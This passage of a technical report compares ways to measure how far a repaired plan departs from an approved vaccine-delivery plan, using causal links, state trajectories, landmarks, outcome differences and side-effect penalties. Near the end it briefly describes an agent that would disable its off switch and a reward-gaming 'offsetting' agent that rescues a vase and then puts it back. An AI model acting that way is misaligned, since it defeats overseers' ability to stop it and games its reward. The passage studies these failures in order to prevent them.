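Kambhampati and Hendler point out a drawback of this rule. Suppose a traveller's plan meets two goals, taking a flight and reading a newspaper, and the traveller buys the paper at the airport. If the flight is no longer needed, the trip to the airport still has a link leaving it, because it supplies the newspaper. PRIAR therefore keeps the trip, even though hardly anyone would go to the airport just for a newspaper.

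For a missing link, PRIAR adds a task to achieve the fact and leaves the planner to work out how. For a failing link, it first checks whether another fact in the new situation supports the same condition. If not, the repair depends on how the modeler classified the condition. The planner may act to restore an ordinary precondition, but it may only check whether a filter condition holds.

How the model's author classifies a condition can decide which delivery repair PRIAR considers first. If "van 1 in working order" is an ordinary precondition, PRIAR adds a task to get the van working, and the planner produces Repair A, which starts with looking for a contractor. If it is a filter condition on the choice of a van for the transport task, PRIAR discards load, drive and unload and has the planner find another way to transport the box, which leads to Repair B or C.

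The planner then fills in the new tasks, and PRIAR steers it towards options that disturb the surviving links least. For each option, it estimates how many links of each kind would break, and gives more weight to those that would be harder to repair. In a test with toy blocks, the planner has to take block K off block I, and the final stack is to have L on K, K on J and J on I. J must move onto I before K goes on top of it, so PRIAR puts K on the table rather than straight onto J. This is the option with the fewest conflicts.

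The same mechanism avoids the double payment that a careless action count can favor. PRIAR checks whether the facts that the old steps were meant to produce already hold. If the supplier has been paid, later steps can take that fact from the current situation, so PRIAR can drop the payment step.

PRIAR does not guarantee the smallest causal-link distance, because its ranking of options is a heuristic. Its weights also reflect the planner's work rather than the approver's concerns. Kambhampati and Hendler mainly wanted to save computing time. In about 80 sets of trials with toy blocks, reusing a plan took on average 79% less time than planning from scratch. These trials do not show whether a person who had approved the old plan would accept the new one.

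The task tree does offer a rough guide to how important each link is. Kambhampati and Hendler observe that people usually write planning models with the more important links at higher levels of the tree. They suggest that a planner could use the levels to catch the airport case, though PRIAR doesn't.

### Steps that serve a larger task

The tree also gives a less crude way to match steps than ignoring names. In a hierarchical plan, load(box, van 2) replaces load(box, van 1) because both serve the transport task. If transport counts as a single step, with only the links that cross its boundary, Repair A shares 5 of 8 links with the approved plan and Repair B shares 4 of 8, so their distances are 0.375 and 0.5. Changes inside the task no longer count against Repair B, but it still loses two links because a different van has to be at D and in working order.

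*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFixer, a system for hierarchical task network (HTN) planning that uses the tree to limit how much of a plan it reopens. SHOPFixer uses causal links to find the earliest task that a disturbance has undermined, then restarts planning from the task directly above it. Actions already carried out stay as they are. In the delivery, the disturbance undermines drive(van 1), so SHOPFixer would reopen the transport task.

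Reopening a small part of the tree doesn't ensure a small change to the plan. When SHOPFixer repairs a task, it loses the earlier plan for the tasks that follow under the same parent, so the planner has to plan them again. It can also reopen tasks unnecessarily. If a step needs either of two facts and both hold, SHOPFixer records a link for only one of them. If that fact stops holding, SHOPFixer detects a failure even though the other fact still supports the step. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a step that needs some employee at some monitoring station. If several employees are at their stations and the one named in the link leaves, the step's condition is still met.

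Goldman and colleagues measure stability with normalised compression distance rather than by comparing links. This distance estimates how much two texts have in common from how well a compression program can store them together. They prefer it to counting actions, partly because an action count treats replacing truck 1 with truck 2 as just as large a change as replacing it with a boat. By their measure, repaired plans were closer to the originals than plans made from scratch, both for their own planner and for LPG. But two plans whose texts compress well together may still have different reasons for their steps. The names "van 2" and "van 3" are about equally close to "van 1", so this measure would hardly separate Repairs B and C either.

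*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* compares SHOPFixer with two other algorithms, IPyHOPPER and REWRITE, and proves that each implements a different definition of repair. The differences concern methods, which are recipes for breaking a task into smaller ones and can have their own preconditions.

| Algorithm | What makes a new plan a repair |
|---|---|
| SHOPFixer | The remaining actions can run, and the preconditions of the methods behind them hold when those methods begin |
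| IPyHOPPER | The remaining actions can run |
| REWRITE | The actions already taken and the new ones together form a plan that the methods could have produced from the beginning |

Suppose the depot has a method for transporting vaccine that requires an inspected van, while the drive action requires only a working one. If the inspection lapses before loading, every action can still run. IPyHOPPER would continue the plan, but SHOPFixer would treat the lapse as a failure and look for a repair. A method's preconditions are one place to record why someone chose a way of doing a task, even if no action depends on that reason.

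REWRITE differs from SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER in how it treats a partly completed task. Suppose a method carries out a task by a, b and c, but c becomes impossible after a and b have been executed. Another method would do the task by a′, b′ and c′. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can restart the task with the second method, giving a, b, a′, b′, c′. REWRITE rejects this sequence if no combination of methods could have produced all of it. However, REWRITE does not favour repairs that keep the unexecuted part of the old plan, so it can replace all of that part.

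The study proves that IPyHOPPER allows every repair that SHOPFixer allows, and some that SHOPFixer does not. REWRITE allows some repairs that the other two do not, and they allow some that REWRITE does not. SHOPFixer allows every repair that both REWRITE and IPyHOPPER allow.

These differences affected how often the systems could repair a plan. The researchers ran 50 batches of tests on 20 satellite-observation problems, 20 planetary-rover problems and 30 factory-order problems, with one random disturbance in each plan. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired all the satellite plans, while REWRITE repaired between 60% and 85% of them. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had pointed it at its target. Under REWRITE's definition no repair existed, not even the obvious one of calibrating the instrument again, because the methods for that domain always put an observation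 between two calibrations.

REWRITE also failed on 99 rover problems. In 97 of them, it proved that no repair of the kind it allows exists. On the factory orders, REWRITE and SHOPFixer solved every problem, while IPyHOPPER sometimes ran out of time. The researchers had added a "reset" action to that domain because disturbances would otherwise have made some problems unsolvable, and they say this helped REWRITE too. So whether a plan can be repaired depends on both the definition of repair and how the domain is written.

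IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on small problems, SHOPFixer handled large ones better, and REWRITE was slowest. The researchers had to write their own version of REWRITE, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from its speed. They measured success and running time, not how close each repair was to the original plan. Given these results, an approver who permits minimal repairs has to decide what counts as a repair before asking which one is smallest.

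### Monitoring the reasons

An executor that has the links can detect a problem before an action fails. Kambhampati and Hendler combine the links that enter each action with those that pass over it to list the facts that must hold just before the action for the rest of the plan to work. The list for load(box, van 1) includes "van 1 in working order", because the link that carries this fact to drive(van 1) passes over the loading step. If van 1 breaks down before loading, an executor that checks the list finds the failure without simulating the rest of the plan. It can also skip steps that a chance event has made unnecessary, or repeat steps whose effects have been undone.

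Some reasons for choosing a plan don't appear in the plan itself. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that also monitors the facts that led it to reject alternatives. Suppose landing a helicopter in Washington would have been preferable, but the planner chose another city because Washington had fog. The fog supports no step of the chosen plan, so it appears in no causal link. But if the fog clears, the reason for choosing the other city no longer holds.

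Veloso and colleagues distinguish three responses when a monitored fact changes. The planner can add steps if the plan relied on a fact that has become false, cut steps if a fact they were meant to achieve has become true, or switch to an alternative that now looks better. The researchers designed the method mainly for changes that occur during planning, which might take days for a military operation, rather than during execution. They left open how the planner should decide whether a change deserves a response.

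That decision needs more care once someone has approved the plan. An executor that switches to Washington when the fog clears may be following the planner's original preference, but it also abandons an approved plan that still works. The same monitor could instead alert the approver.

### Why a plan works and why a person accepted it

The main objection to measuring repairs by causal links is that the links explain why a plan works, which may not be why a person accepted it. The delivery supports this objection because its nine links include nothing about temperature or keys, even though they fully explain how the box reaches C and how the clinic gets notice. They also include "van 1 at D" twice, which the approver probably never thought about. Better planning software would not add the missing facts, because a correct list of causal links leaves out every fact that no step or goal needs.

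Some planning systems record more than the causal reasons for each step. Polyak and Tate review them in *Rationale in Planning*, which divides the rationale of a plan into causality, dependencies and decisions. An early example is a decision graph that Hayes built for a route planner. It connected each step to the decision that introduced it, and each decision to the later ones that depended on it. If a robot found a door locked, the program could go back to the decision to use that door and discard only what followed from it.

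Polyak and Tate also argue that an executor with access to the causes behind a plan is better able to correct minor violations itself instead of going back to the planner. This is close to what an approver permits when allowing minimal repairs. But much of the rationale in such systems comes from the planner's own choices. A record that the planner picked van 1 because it came first in a list would be accurate, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know why the approver agreed.

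The approver's reasons can also be written as causal links. We can add an imaginary step called "approval" at the end of the plan, next to the goal, and record the link (start, box cold, approval). This link means that the approver was counting on the box, which was cold at the start, to be cold at the end. Repair C breaks this link, and Repairs A and B keep it.

| Distance with the cold recorded | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
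|---|---|---|---|
| Each van by its own name | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Van names ignored | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |

Repairs B and C no longer tie, but the result is still unsatisfactory because, with names ignored, the repair that delivers warm vaccine is closer to the approved plan than the one that calls a contractor. Keeping the vaccine cold is only one of ten links, and breaking it adds no more to the distance than breaking any other. Recording more reasons makes this worse. If the approver also records that no contractor should hold a depot key, Repair C's distance falls from 1/10 to 1/11, though the box arrives just as warm.

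The approver's links therefore need either much larger weights than the others or a rule that the executor may not break them without asking. Such a rule excludes Repair C, however many other links it keeps, and also excludes Repair A if the approver has mentioned the key.

All this depends on the approver stating the reasons. The difficulties that Klassen and colleagues describe with goals also apply here, since someone who forgets to include refrigeration in the goal may also forget to record it as a reason. Recording why alternatives were rejected may help. An approver asked to list everything that matters about van 1 might not think of refrigeration, but probably would if asked why van 3 was unsuitable.

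## Comparing the states the plans pass through

The delivery's causal links leave out "box cold" unless someone adds it, but the states include it. The box is cold after each of the four actions in the approved plan, but warm after three of the four in Repair C. Comparing the states therefore reveals the difference even if nobody has recorded refrigeration as a reason. Trajectory divergence measures how far apart two such sequences of states are.

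Comparing states also doesn't depend on how the actions are named. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) measure the difference between plans so that planners can offer users a varied choice. They note that states allow comparisons between plans of different kinds, such as a list of actions and a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state). In one of their examples, two plans share no actions, but their states are only 0.72 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. However, comparing states requires simulating both plans, whereas actions can be counted from the written plans alone.

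Comparing states also shows what happens before the plan ends. Suppose Repair C had an extra step in which the clinic's staff refrigerate the box after unloading it. The box would be cold again at the end, but the vaccine might be ruined. The states after the drive and after unloading would still show a warm box.

### The state-sequence formula

The distance between two states s and t is the share of their facts that hold in only one of them:

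Δ(s, t) = 1 − |s ∩ t| / |s ∪ t|

To compare two plans, Nguyen and colleagues pair their states by position, leave out the initial state, and count each state without a partner as 1, the maximum. If the longer plan has k states and the shorter one has k′, the distance is

(1/k) × [Δ(s₁, t₁) + … + Δ(sₖ′, tₖ′) + (k − k′)]

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula to compare a robot's plan with the plan an observer expects. A repair can be compared with an approved plan in the same way, but the approved plan cannot run after the breakdown, so the reference is the sequence of states it would have produced if van 1 were working.

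For Repair A the calculation is:

| Position | Approved plan | Repair A | Shared facts | All facts | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after load | after fix | 7 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | after drive | after load | 7 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | after unload | after drive | 7 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | after notify | after unload | 8 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | none | after notify | | | 1.00 |

In the first row, the facts that hold on only one side are "box in van 1", "box at D" and "contractor holds a depot key". The distances add up to 2.10, and dividing by 5 gives 0.42. The same method gives 0.48 for Repair B and 0.55 for Repair C. This measure therefore puts B closer to the approved plan than C, whereas neither the action count nor the original causal links could separate the two with the vans named.

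### When one extra step shifts the rest

Most of Repair A's distance comes from the step it inserts. After fix(van 1), the repair runs one step behind the approved plan, so each row of the table compares different moments of the same journey. If we skip the state after fixing and compare loading with loading, driving with driving and so on, the distances are 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/10. Their average is about 0.11, all of it from the contractor's key. About three quarters of the original 0.42 therefore comes from the timing of the steps and the extra state.

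Nguyen and colleagues also give a version in which the shorter plan stays in its last state until the longer one ends. This lowers Repair A's distance to 0.24, because the unmatched state now counts as 0.1 instead of 1, but the other four rows are still misaligned. In their experiments with delivery problems, the state distance depended heavily on the difference in plan length.

A more general remedy is to align the sequences before comparing them. Dynamic time warping, a standard technique for sequences that run at different speeds, pairs states in order but lets one state pair with several neighbours. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out the rules: the two first elements form a pair, so do the two last, and the pairing moves forward without skipping any element. The cheapest alignment up to positions i and j costs

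D(i, j) = Δ(sᵢ, tⱼ) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

and a program can fill in the whole table of costs from the beginning. *SAT-RTS* (2026) applies the method to sequences of battle states in strategy games, with a distance between states designed for those games.

Warping cannot skip the state after fix(van 1), so it pairs that state with the approved plan's state after loading, at a distance of 0.30. Each later state pairs with its counterpart, and the average distance over the five pairs is 0.15. Repairs B and C stay at 0.48 and 0.55 because their steps already line up.

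Warping ignores how long a plan stays in a state. Suppose the model has a "wait" action that changes no facts, and the driver waits twice at the clinic before unloading. The repeated states all pair with the approved plan's state after driving, so the warped distance is 0. Comparing by position gives 0.42, the same as for Repair A. Neither distance is clearly right, because a wait may be harmless or may spoil the vaccine. A common safeguard allows positions i and j to pair only if |i − j| ≤ w. This limits how far the sequences can drift apart, but someone has to choose w, and no alignment exists if w is smaller than the difference in the sequences' lengths.

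Warping also violates the triangle inequality. Let a and b be two states with no facts in common. If distances are summed over the paired states, the sequence "a" is at distance 1 from "b", and "b" is at distance 0 from "b, b, b", but "a" is at distance 3 from "b, b, b" because a has to pair with each b. Limiting the distance of each successive repair would therefore not limit the total drift from the approved plan.

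An alignment also assumes that the two sequences show roughly the same process. *SiBBlInGS* (2023), a method for analysing repeated recordings, states this as a condition for using warping. Gong and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic State Warping*, warn that warping can match points with different meanings, such as a peak and a valley, because their values are close. In the delivery, warping can match two states that differ only in whether the box is warm or cold, since they are just 1/8 apart.

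Skipping states without a penalty, as in the calculation that gave 0.11, can hide even more. A repair could let the box get warm and then chill it again, and the comparison could skip every state in which it was warm, although those states were the reason to consider a trajectory measure.

### Which facts fill the states

Repair C's final state differs from the approved plan's in six facts. Four are about van positions, since van 1 is at D instead of C and van 3 is at C instead of D. The other two are that van 1 is out of order and the box is warm. The formula counts all six equally, so the warm box adds only 0.07 to the distance, which is the difference between the distances for Repairs B and C.

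Facts that never change also affect the distance. Suppose the depot has another twenty vans, all parked and in working order throughout. They add forty shared facts to every state, which makes any two states more alike. Repair B's distance falls to 0.10 and Repair C's to 0.11. Repair A's falls only to 0.24, because its unmatched state still counts as 1, so it goes from being the closest repair to the most distant.

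Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, noticed the same dependence in a warehouse problem. They compared two plans that differ only in which truck does the work, and found a similarity of 0.25 by actions and 0.79 by states, where 1 means identical. They note that the state measure can capture this resemblance only if facts about the trucks are a small enough share of all the facts. A modeller who added more detail about each truck could make the same two plans look less alike.

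The table shows how far such choices affect the three repairs. Each row changes one thing about the original calculation.

| Version of the state comparison | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula and facts | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Load, drive and unload as one action | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| "Van 1 in working order" left out | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Twenty idle vans added | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
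| "Box cold" counted ten times | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The second row shows that the states depend partly on how people describe a plan. Renaming an action changes nothing, but merging three actions into one removes two of the states to compare, which makes Repair B the closest. In the third row, leaving out the fact that Van 1 is out of order is enough to put B ahead of A. The van is out of order throughout Repairs B and C, so the original formula adds the breakdown to their distances in every state, although neither repair caused it.

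Only the last row puts Repair C far behind the others. Facts can carry weights just as actions can, but whoever sets the weights again has to know that the cold matters. Comparing whole states seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) presents a framework for producing varied plans in which the modeller explicitly chooses what matters by defining the features that distinguish one behaviour from another. These features replace a distance function.

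The formula also implicitly weights facts by how long they hold. The contractor in Repair A gets the key in the first step, so the key appears in all five of the repair's states. If he got it in the last step, it would appear in only one. Either way, he leaves with a key to the depot, and the risk to the depot after the delivery is the same.

### Comparing only what the goal requires

One response is to compare only the facts that a plan needs to succeed. Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, does this with landmarks, which are conditions that every valid plan must make true at some point. A landmark can be a single fact, such as "box at C", or a set of alternatives. For example, every valid delivery must put the box in van 1, van 2 or van 3. Bryce's measure uses only landmarks with alternatives, since all valid plans satisfy the single facts.

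For each such landmark φ, let φ(P) be the alternatives that plan P makes true. The landmark distance between P and R is the average, over all these landmarks, of

1 − |φ(P) ∩ φ(R)| / |φ(P) ∪ φ(R)|

Bryce argues that plans can look different and still mean the same thing. In his example, a traveller has to pass through one of four towns to reach a destination. One plan goes through the first town, and a second does the same but adds a side trip from there and back. The side trip adds two actions and a new state but doesn't help the traveller reach the destination, and the landmark distance between the two plans is 0. A third plan goes through a different town and is at distance 1 from both. Similarly, if actions name a truck but their preconditions and effects never mention it, changing the truck changes only the text of the plan.

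Two plans with a landmark distance above 0 always reach the goal in causally different ways, but plans with a distance of 0 may still differ causally, partly because the measure depends on which landmarks a program finds. In Bryce's example, two plans reach the same town through different villages, but their distance is 0 because the program finds no landmark that includes the villages.

Bryce built a planner called DLAMA that searches for sets of four plans with different landmarks, and compared it with two planners that search for sets of four plans with different actions. On artificial road networks with pointless side trips, one of the action-based planners, LPG-d, made its plans differ by adding side trips, which produced large action distances but small landmark distances. DLAMA reached the maximum on both measures with shorter plans. On problems from five planning-competition domains,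 sets with large landmark distances also tended to have large action distances, but sets with large action distances often did not have large landmark distances. Bryce argues that state distances have the same weakness as action distances, because states also contain facts irrelevant to the goal, but the experiments did not measure state distances.

These planners were meant to produce varied plans, and adding a pointless side trip is a poor way to vary a plan. An approver, however, may well want to know if the executor takes the vaccine on a side trip, even though the trip contributes nothing to the goal.

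The delivery has two landmarks that are not already true at the start and can be satisfied in more than one way: the box must be in some van, and some van must be at C. Repair A satisfies both in the same way as the approved plan, so its distance is 0. Repairs B and C satisfy both with a different van, so each is at distance 1. The measure leaves out the twenty idle vans, but it also leaves out the cold and the key, because a valid plan can do without either.

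Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a similar measure that takes less computation and records only the step at which a plan achieves each part of the goal. It gives their two truck plans a similarity of 1. In the delivery example, Repairs B and C put the box at C in the third step and notify the clinic in the fourth, as the approved plan does, so both have a distance of 0. Repair A does both one step later and differs from the approved plan in three of its five positions, so its distance is 0.6. The two measures therefore rank the repairs in opposite orders, although both focus on the goal.

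### Execution traces in program repair

Repairing computer programs involves a similar choice between comparing text and comparing behaviour. In *Qlose* (2016), D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh wanted to correct students' programs without replacing the student's intended approach. Their tool, Qlose, combines the size of the textual change with the distance between execution traces, the sequences of program lines and variable values a program goes through as it runs.

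In the main example, a student's program should check whether a character appears in a text up to a given position, but it stops one position too early. One repair extends the loop by one position. Another replaces the comparison inside the loop with a check that the character being searched for is a question mark, which happens to give the right answer on every test supplied. Each repair changes a single expression, and the new expressions are equally long, so both repairs are at the same textual distance from the original program.

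D'Antoni and colleagues compare two programs' traces, the sequences of states they go through, position by position. They add 1 wherever the states differ, then add the difference in length. This is close to the state-sequence formula, except that two states either match completely or not at all. On one test, the original program goes through ten states and the question-mark version goes through four, two of which differ from the original's, so the trace distance is 2 + 6 = 8. The repair that extends the loop has a distance of 0.

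Qlose combines the measures in a fixed order. It first finds the smallest number of expressions that have to change. Among the repairs with that number of changes, it then minimises the sum of the trace distance and the size of the new expressions. D’Antoni and colleagues tried three versions on 11 programs of 4 to 10 lines:

| What the tool minimised | Desired repairs, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Textual distance only | 6 |
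| Trace distance only | 6 (and one timeout) |
| Both | 11 |

Adding traces therefore corrected all five undesired repairs the textual distance had produced. For two programs, neither measure alone gave the desired repair (in one case because the trace-only version ran out of time), but the combination did. The combined version took at most about 18 seconds per program, whereas the trace-only version took about three minutes on one program and exceeded the 20-minute limit on another. But the sample is very small, and the researchers judged the repairs themselves, inferring from each faulty program which algorithm the student had intended.

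Qlose compares traces only on tests that both the original program and the repair pass, so it does not penalise a repair for changing the behaviour that was wrong. An executor usually can't do this, because a delivery plan normally has one run and the breakdown has already disrupted it. The state-sequence formula therefore counts van 1 being out of order towards the distance of Repairs B and C.

The order in which Qlose applies its measures still suggests that trajectories could break ties between plan repairs. Repair A has the smallest action edit distance, so it would be chosen before any states were compared. But if no contractor is available, Repairs B and C tie at six edits, and B has the smaller state-sequence distance in every version in the table. If the model didn't include the fact "box cold", the two repairs would still be tied.

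## Comparing where the plans end up

The clinic's staff receive a box and a notice but never see the delivery plan, and the approver may care about little beyond the box and the notice. If people approve a plan for its results, a repair is close to the approved plan when it leaves the world as that plan would have left it. The steps, the reasons for them and the states along the way then matter only if they affect the final state.

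"The same result" can mean that the repaired plan meets the stated goal, that it ends in exactly the same state as the original plan, or that it matches the original's cost, time and quality.

### Three readings of the same result

Every valid repair meets the stated goal by definition, so a distance measure based only on meeting that goal cannot rank them. Repairs A, B and C all have a distance of zero.

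The tie would be harmless if stated goals included everything people wanted. *Goal Alignment* (2023) formally defines a stated goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving the person's real goal. Repair C is such a sequence. In that paper's setting, the plan the person expected the robot to follow contains the missing information. If the approved plan would have achieved the real goal, as the approver believed, any repair that ends in exactly the same state also achieves it, including the parts nobody wrote down.

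This is the main argument for comparing whole final states. The outcome difference counts the facts that hold in only one of them:

outcome difference(P, R) = |final(P) \ final(R)| + |final(R) \ final(P)|

Here final(P) is the state that the approved plan would have reached if van 1 had kept working.

| Repair | Only in the approved outcome | Only in the repair's outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
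| A | nothing | contractor holds a depot key | 1 |
| B | van 1 at C; van 2 at D; van 1 in working order | van 1 at D; van 2 at C | 5 |
| C | van 1 at C; van 3 at D; van 1 in working order; box cold | van 1 at D; van 3 at C | 6 |

Comparing end states avoids some difficulties of the earlier measures. Repair A's extra step no longer misaligns the comparison, and merging load, drive and unload into one action doesn't change any of the three scores. But only an exact match guarantees that a repair achieves the real goal, since even a single differing fact may be one the goal depends on.

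The third reading compares cost, time and quality. Planners usually add up the costs of the actions, so the cost difference is c(R) − c(P). Suppose Repair A costs $300 more than the approved plan, Repair B costs $10 more, and Repair C saves $10 because van 3 has no cooling unit to run. By cost alone, C is the best repair and ties with B for the closest to the approved plan. Whether a saving counts as a departure depends on the approver, who may not mind a cheaper delivery but may want to know why it is cheaper.

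Costs and facts can be combined into one total, cost difference + λ × outcome difference, where λ is the price in dollars of one changed fact. Repair C has the lowest total if λ is below 20, B if it is between 20 and 72.5, and A if it is higher. Someone who tries only 10 and 100 won't see that B can have the lowest total. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same problem with penalties for side effects. The weight has to convert between units, and a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may jump from a system that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

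### Which facts should count

Four of Repair B's five differences concern which van is where. If we ignore van positions, the scores become 1, 1 and 2. If we also ignore the breakdown, which no repair caused, they become 1, 0 and 1. Repair B is then a perfect match, but the measure gives the same weight to an outsider having a depot key as to a box of vaccine being warm.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with measures that record only the size of a change. In their example, a system running a chemical plant receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste, so it has a reason to prefer a reaction that makes a little toxic waste to one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising or lowering the penalty doesn't help, because it applies equally to both kinds.

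Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting individual facts. They also suggest scoring a plan by adding up the weights of the goals that other agents could have reached before the plan and cannot reach after it. They illustrate this with a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily squares, and the truck can clean only three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal did not mention and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest such changes made 13 and also blocked all three goals. A plan chosen to protect the animals' goals blocked only one.

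In one of their floor-painting problems, the plan that minimised changed facts reduced them from 6 to 2, but blocked another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The researchers present these tests as a proof of concept on a handful of small problems, and warn that the numbers depend heavily on the domain. Even so, this case shows that changing fewer facts does not always do less harm.

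In the delivery, suppose the clinic wants to use the vaccine, the depot's manager wants to keep outsiders out, and a dispatcher needs a refrigerated van at the depot that afternoon. Each repair blocks one of these goals. Repair C spoils the vaccine, Repair A gives an outsider a key, and Repair B takes van 2 away while van 1 is still broken. The position of a van, which seemed irrelevant in the fact count, matters a good deal to the dispatcher. Someone has to supply the weights, as with weighted facts, and also the list of goals.

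### The outcome a person expected

The counts above use one model of the world to predict both final states. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) uses two models, because a person and a robot may disagree about what the robot can do. In the paper's example, someone asks a greenhouse robot to water plants that stand under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering can and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot uses the hose because that plan has a lower cost. The water shatters the hot lamps, and the sparks set the plants on fire.

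Goal-state divergence is the set of facts that hold in only one of the two final states:

GSD = final(πᴴ, Mᴴ) Δ final(πᴿ, Mᴿ)

πᴴ is the plan the person expects and Mᴴ is the person's model of the robot and the task. πᴿ and Mᴿ are the robot's own plan and model, and Δ is the symmetric difference.

Using two models can change which of two repairs is closer. Suppose van 1's cooling unit failed last week, and the executor's model includes the failure but the approver doesn't know about it. The executor then predicts that the approved plan itself would have delivered a warm box. Repair C differs from that prediction in five facts and Repair B in six, so the repair that delivers warm vaccine is closer than the one that keeps it cold. The order reverses when the baseline is the outcome the approver expected, from which B differs in five facts and C in six. Repair A differs from the executor's prediction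 in one fact and from the approver's expected outcome in two, because the contractor mends the engine but not the cooling unit.

Often nobody knows which plan the person had in mind, so Sikes and colleagues compute the largest and smallest divergence over every pair of plans that reach the goal, one in each model. The true divergence lies between these two bounds. The researchers then search for the lowest-cost changes to the environment that bring both bounds within set limits. The upper bound can be very loose. For example, in an environment with a hose, some plan fetches the hose wherever it is placed, so only removing it lowers the upper bound.

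Plan repair is easier in this respect. Once someone has approved a plan, πᴴ is on file, and only the approver's model remains uncertain.

Sikes and colleagues measured computing time on problems from five standard planning domains. They made each "human" model by deleting five random facts from the starting state, and they altered the goals so that all plans ended in the same state. On most of the Depot problems, their method found suitable changes in about 86 seconds, while trying the possible changes one by one took about 450. The gap was smaller on the Logistics problems, where their method took 30 to 33 seconds and the one-by-one search took 48 to 50. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether a smaller divergence means that a person is less surprised.

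### Counting lost options

Another way to compare two final states is by what one can still do from each. This idea comes from research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns which actions earn reward. The designer reduces the reward by a penalty for unwanted impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of this penalty into two choices: a baseline state and a measure of how far the present state departs from it.

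An obvious measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once it cannot, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at all states. If s is the present state, s′ the baseline and S the set of all states, relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there, and each step multiplies it by a discount γ. If γ is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and the formula gives the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

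To score the delivery this way, we let the vans also drive back to D and take the approved plan's predicted outcome as the baseline. No action cools the box again or recovers the key. With γ at 1, 16 states are reachable from the baseline, because each of the three vans can be in two places and the contractor may or may not have been called in. Repair A loses the 8 states in which he has no key. Repair B also loses 8, because mending van 1 would now require giving him a key. Repair C loses all 16, because the box is cold in every one of them. Van positions no longer affect the score, since a van can drive back, and the warm vaccine now makes Repair C the worst of the three.

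This result is fragile because it depends on how the report's model defines one action, which only Repair A uses. The model lets the contractor "fix" a van that already works. It would be sensible to add a precondition that the van is broken, but then only 8 states would be reachable from the baseline, and each repair would lose all of them, so the difference between the repairs would disappear.

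Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count changes in what the agent could achieve instead of lost states. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, each standing for something that a person might want later. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The attainable-utility penalty is

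penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra rewards. These rewards need not resemble what people really want. In small grid-world tests, five random ones were enough to make the agent cautious, which Turner and colleagues explain by saying that an action which ruins one objective tends to damage many others.

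The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because an agent that a person can't turn off can achieve more. Nor would it count a repair that gives the executor new access to the depot's computers, which removes no options but which an approver might well consider a large change.

Both measures concern what the agent itself can do. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf and still use it, while shorter agents can no longer reach it.

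### The baseline

In both measures, the result depends on what the final state is compared with. The effect is already large in a plain count of differing facts:

| Baseline | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, before the breakdown | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Doing nothing after the breakdown | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Approved plan's predicted outcome | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When the repairs are compared with the first two baselines, most of each score comes from the delivery itself. Under the do-nothing baseline, van 1 also stays broken, so mending it counts as a change and Repair A comes last.

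Before relative reachability and attainable utility were introduced, work on agents that learn to keep their actions reversible used the starting state as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. With either measure, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats it. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

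Using inaction as the baseline creates a different problem. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment instead of doing nothing from the beginning. Their full method passed all five of their grid-world tests. It failed two when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the beginning.

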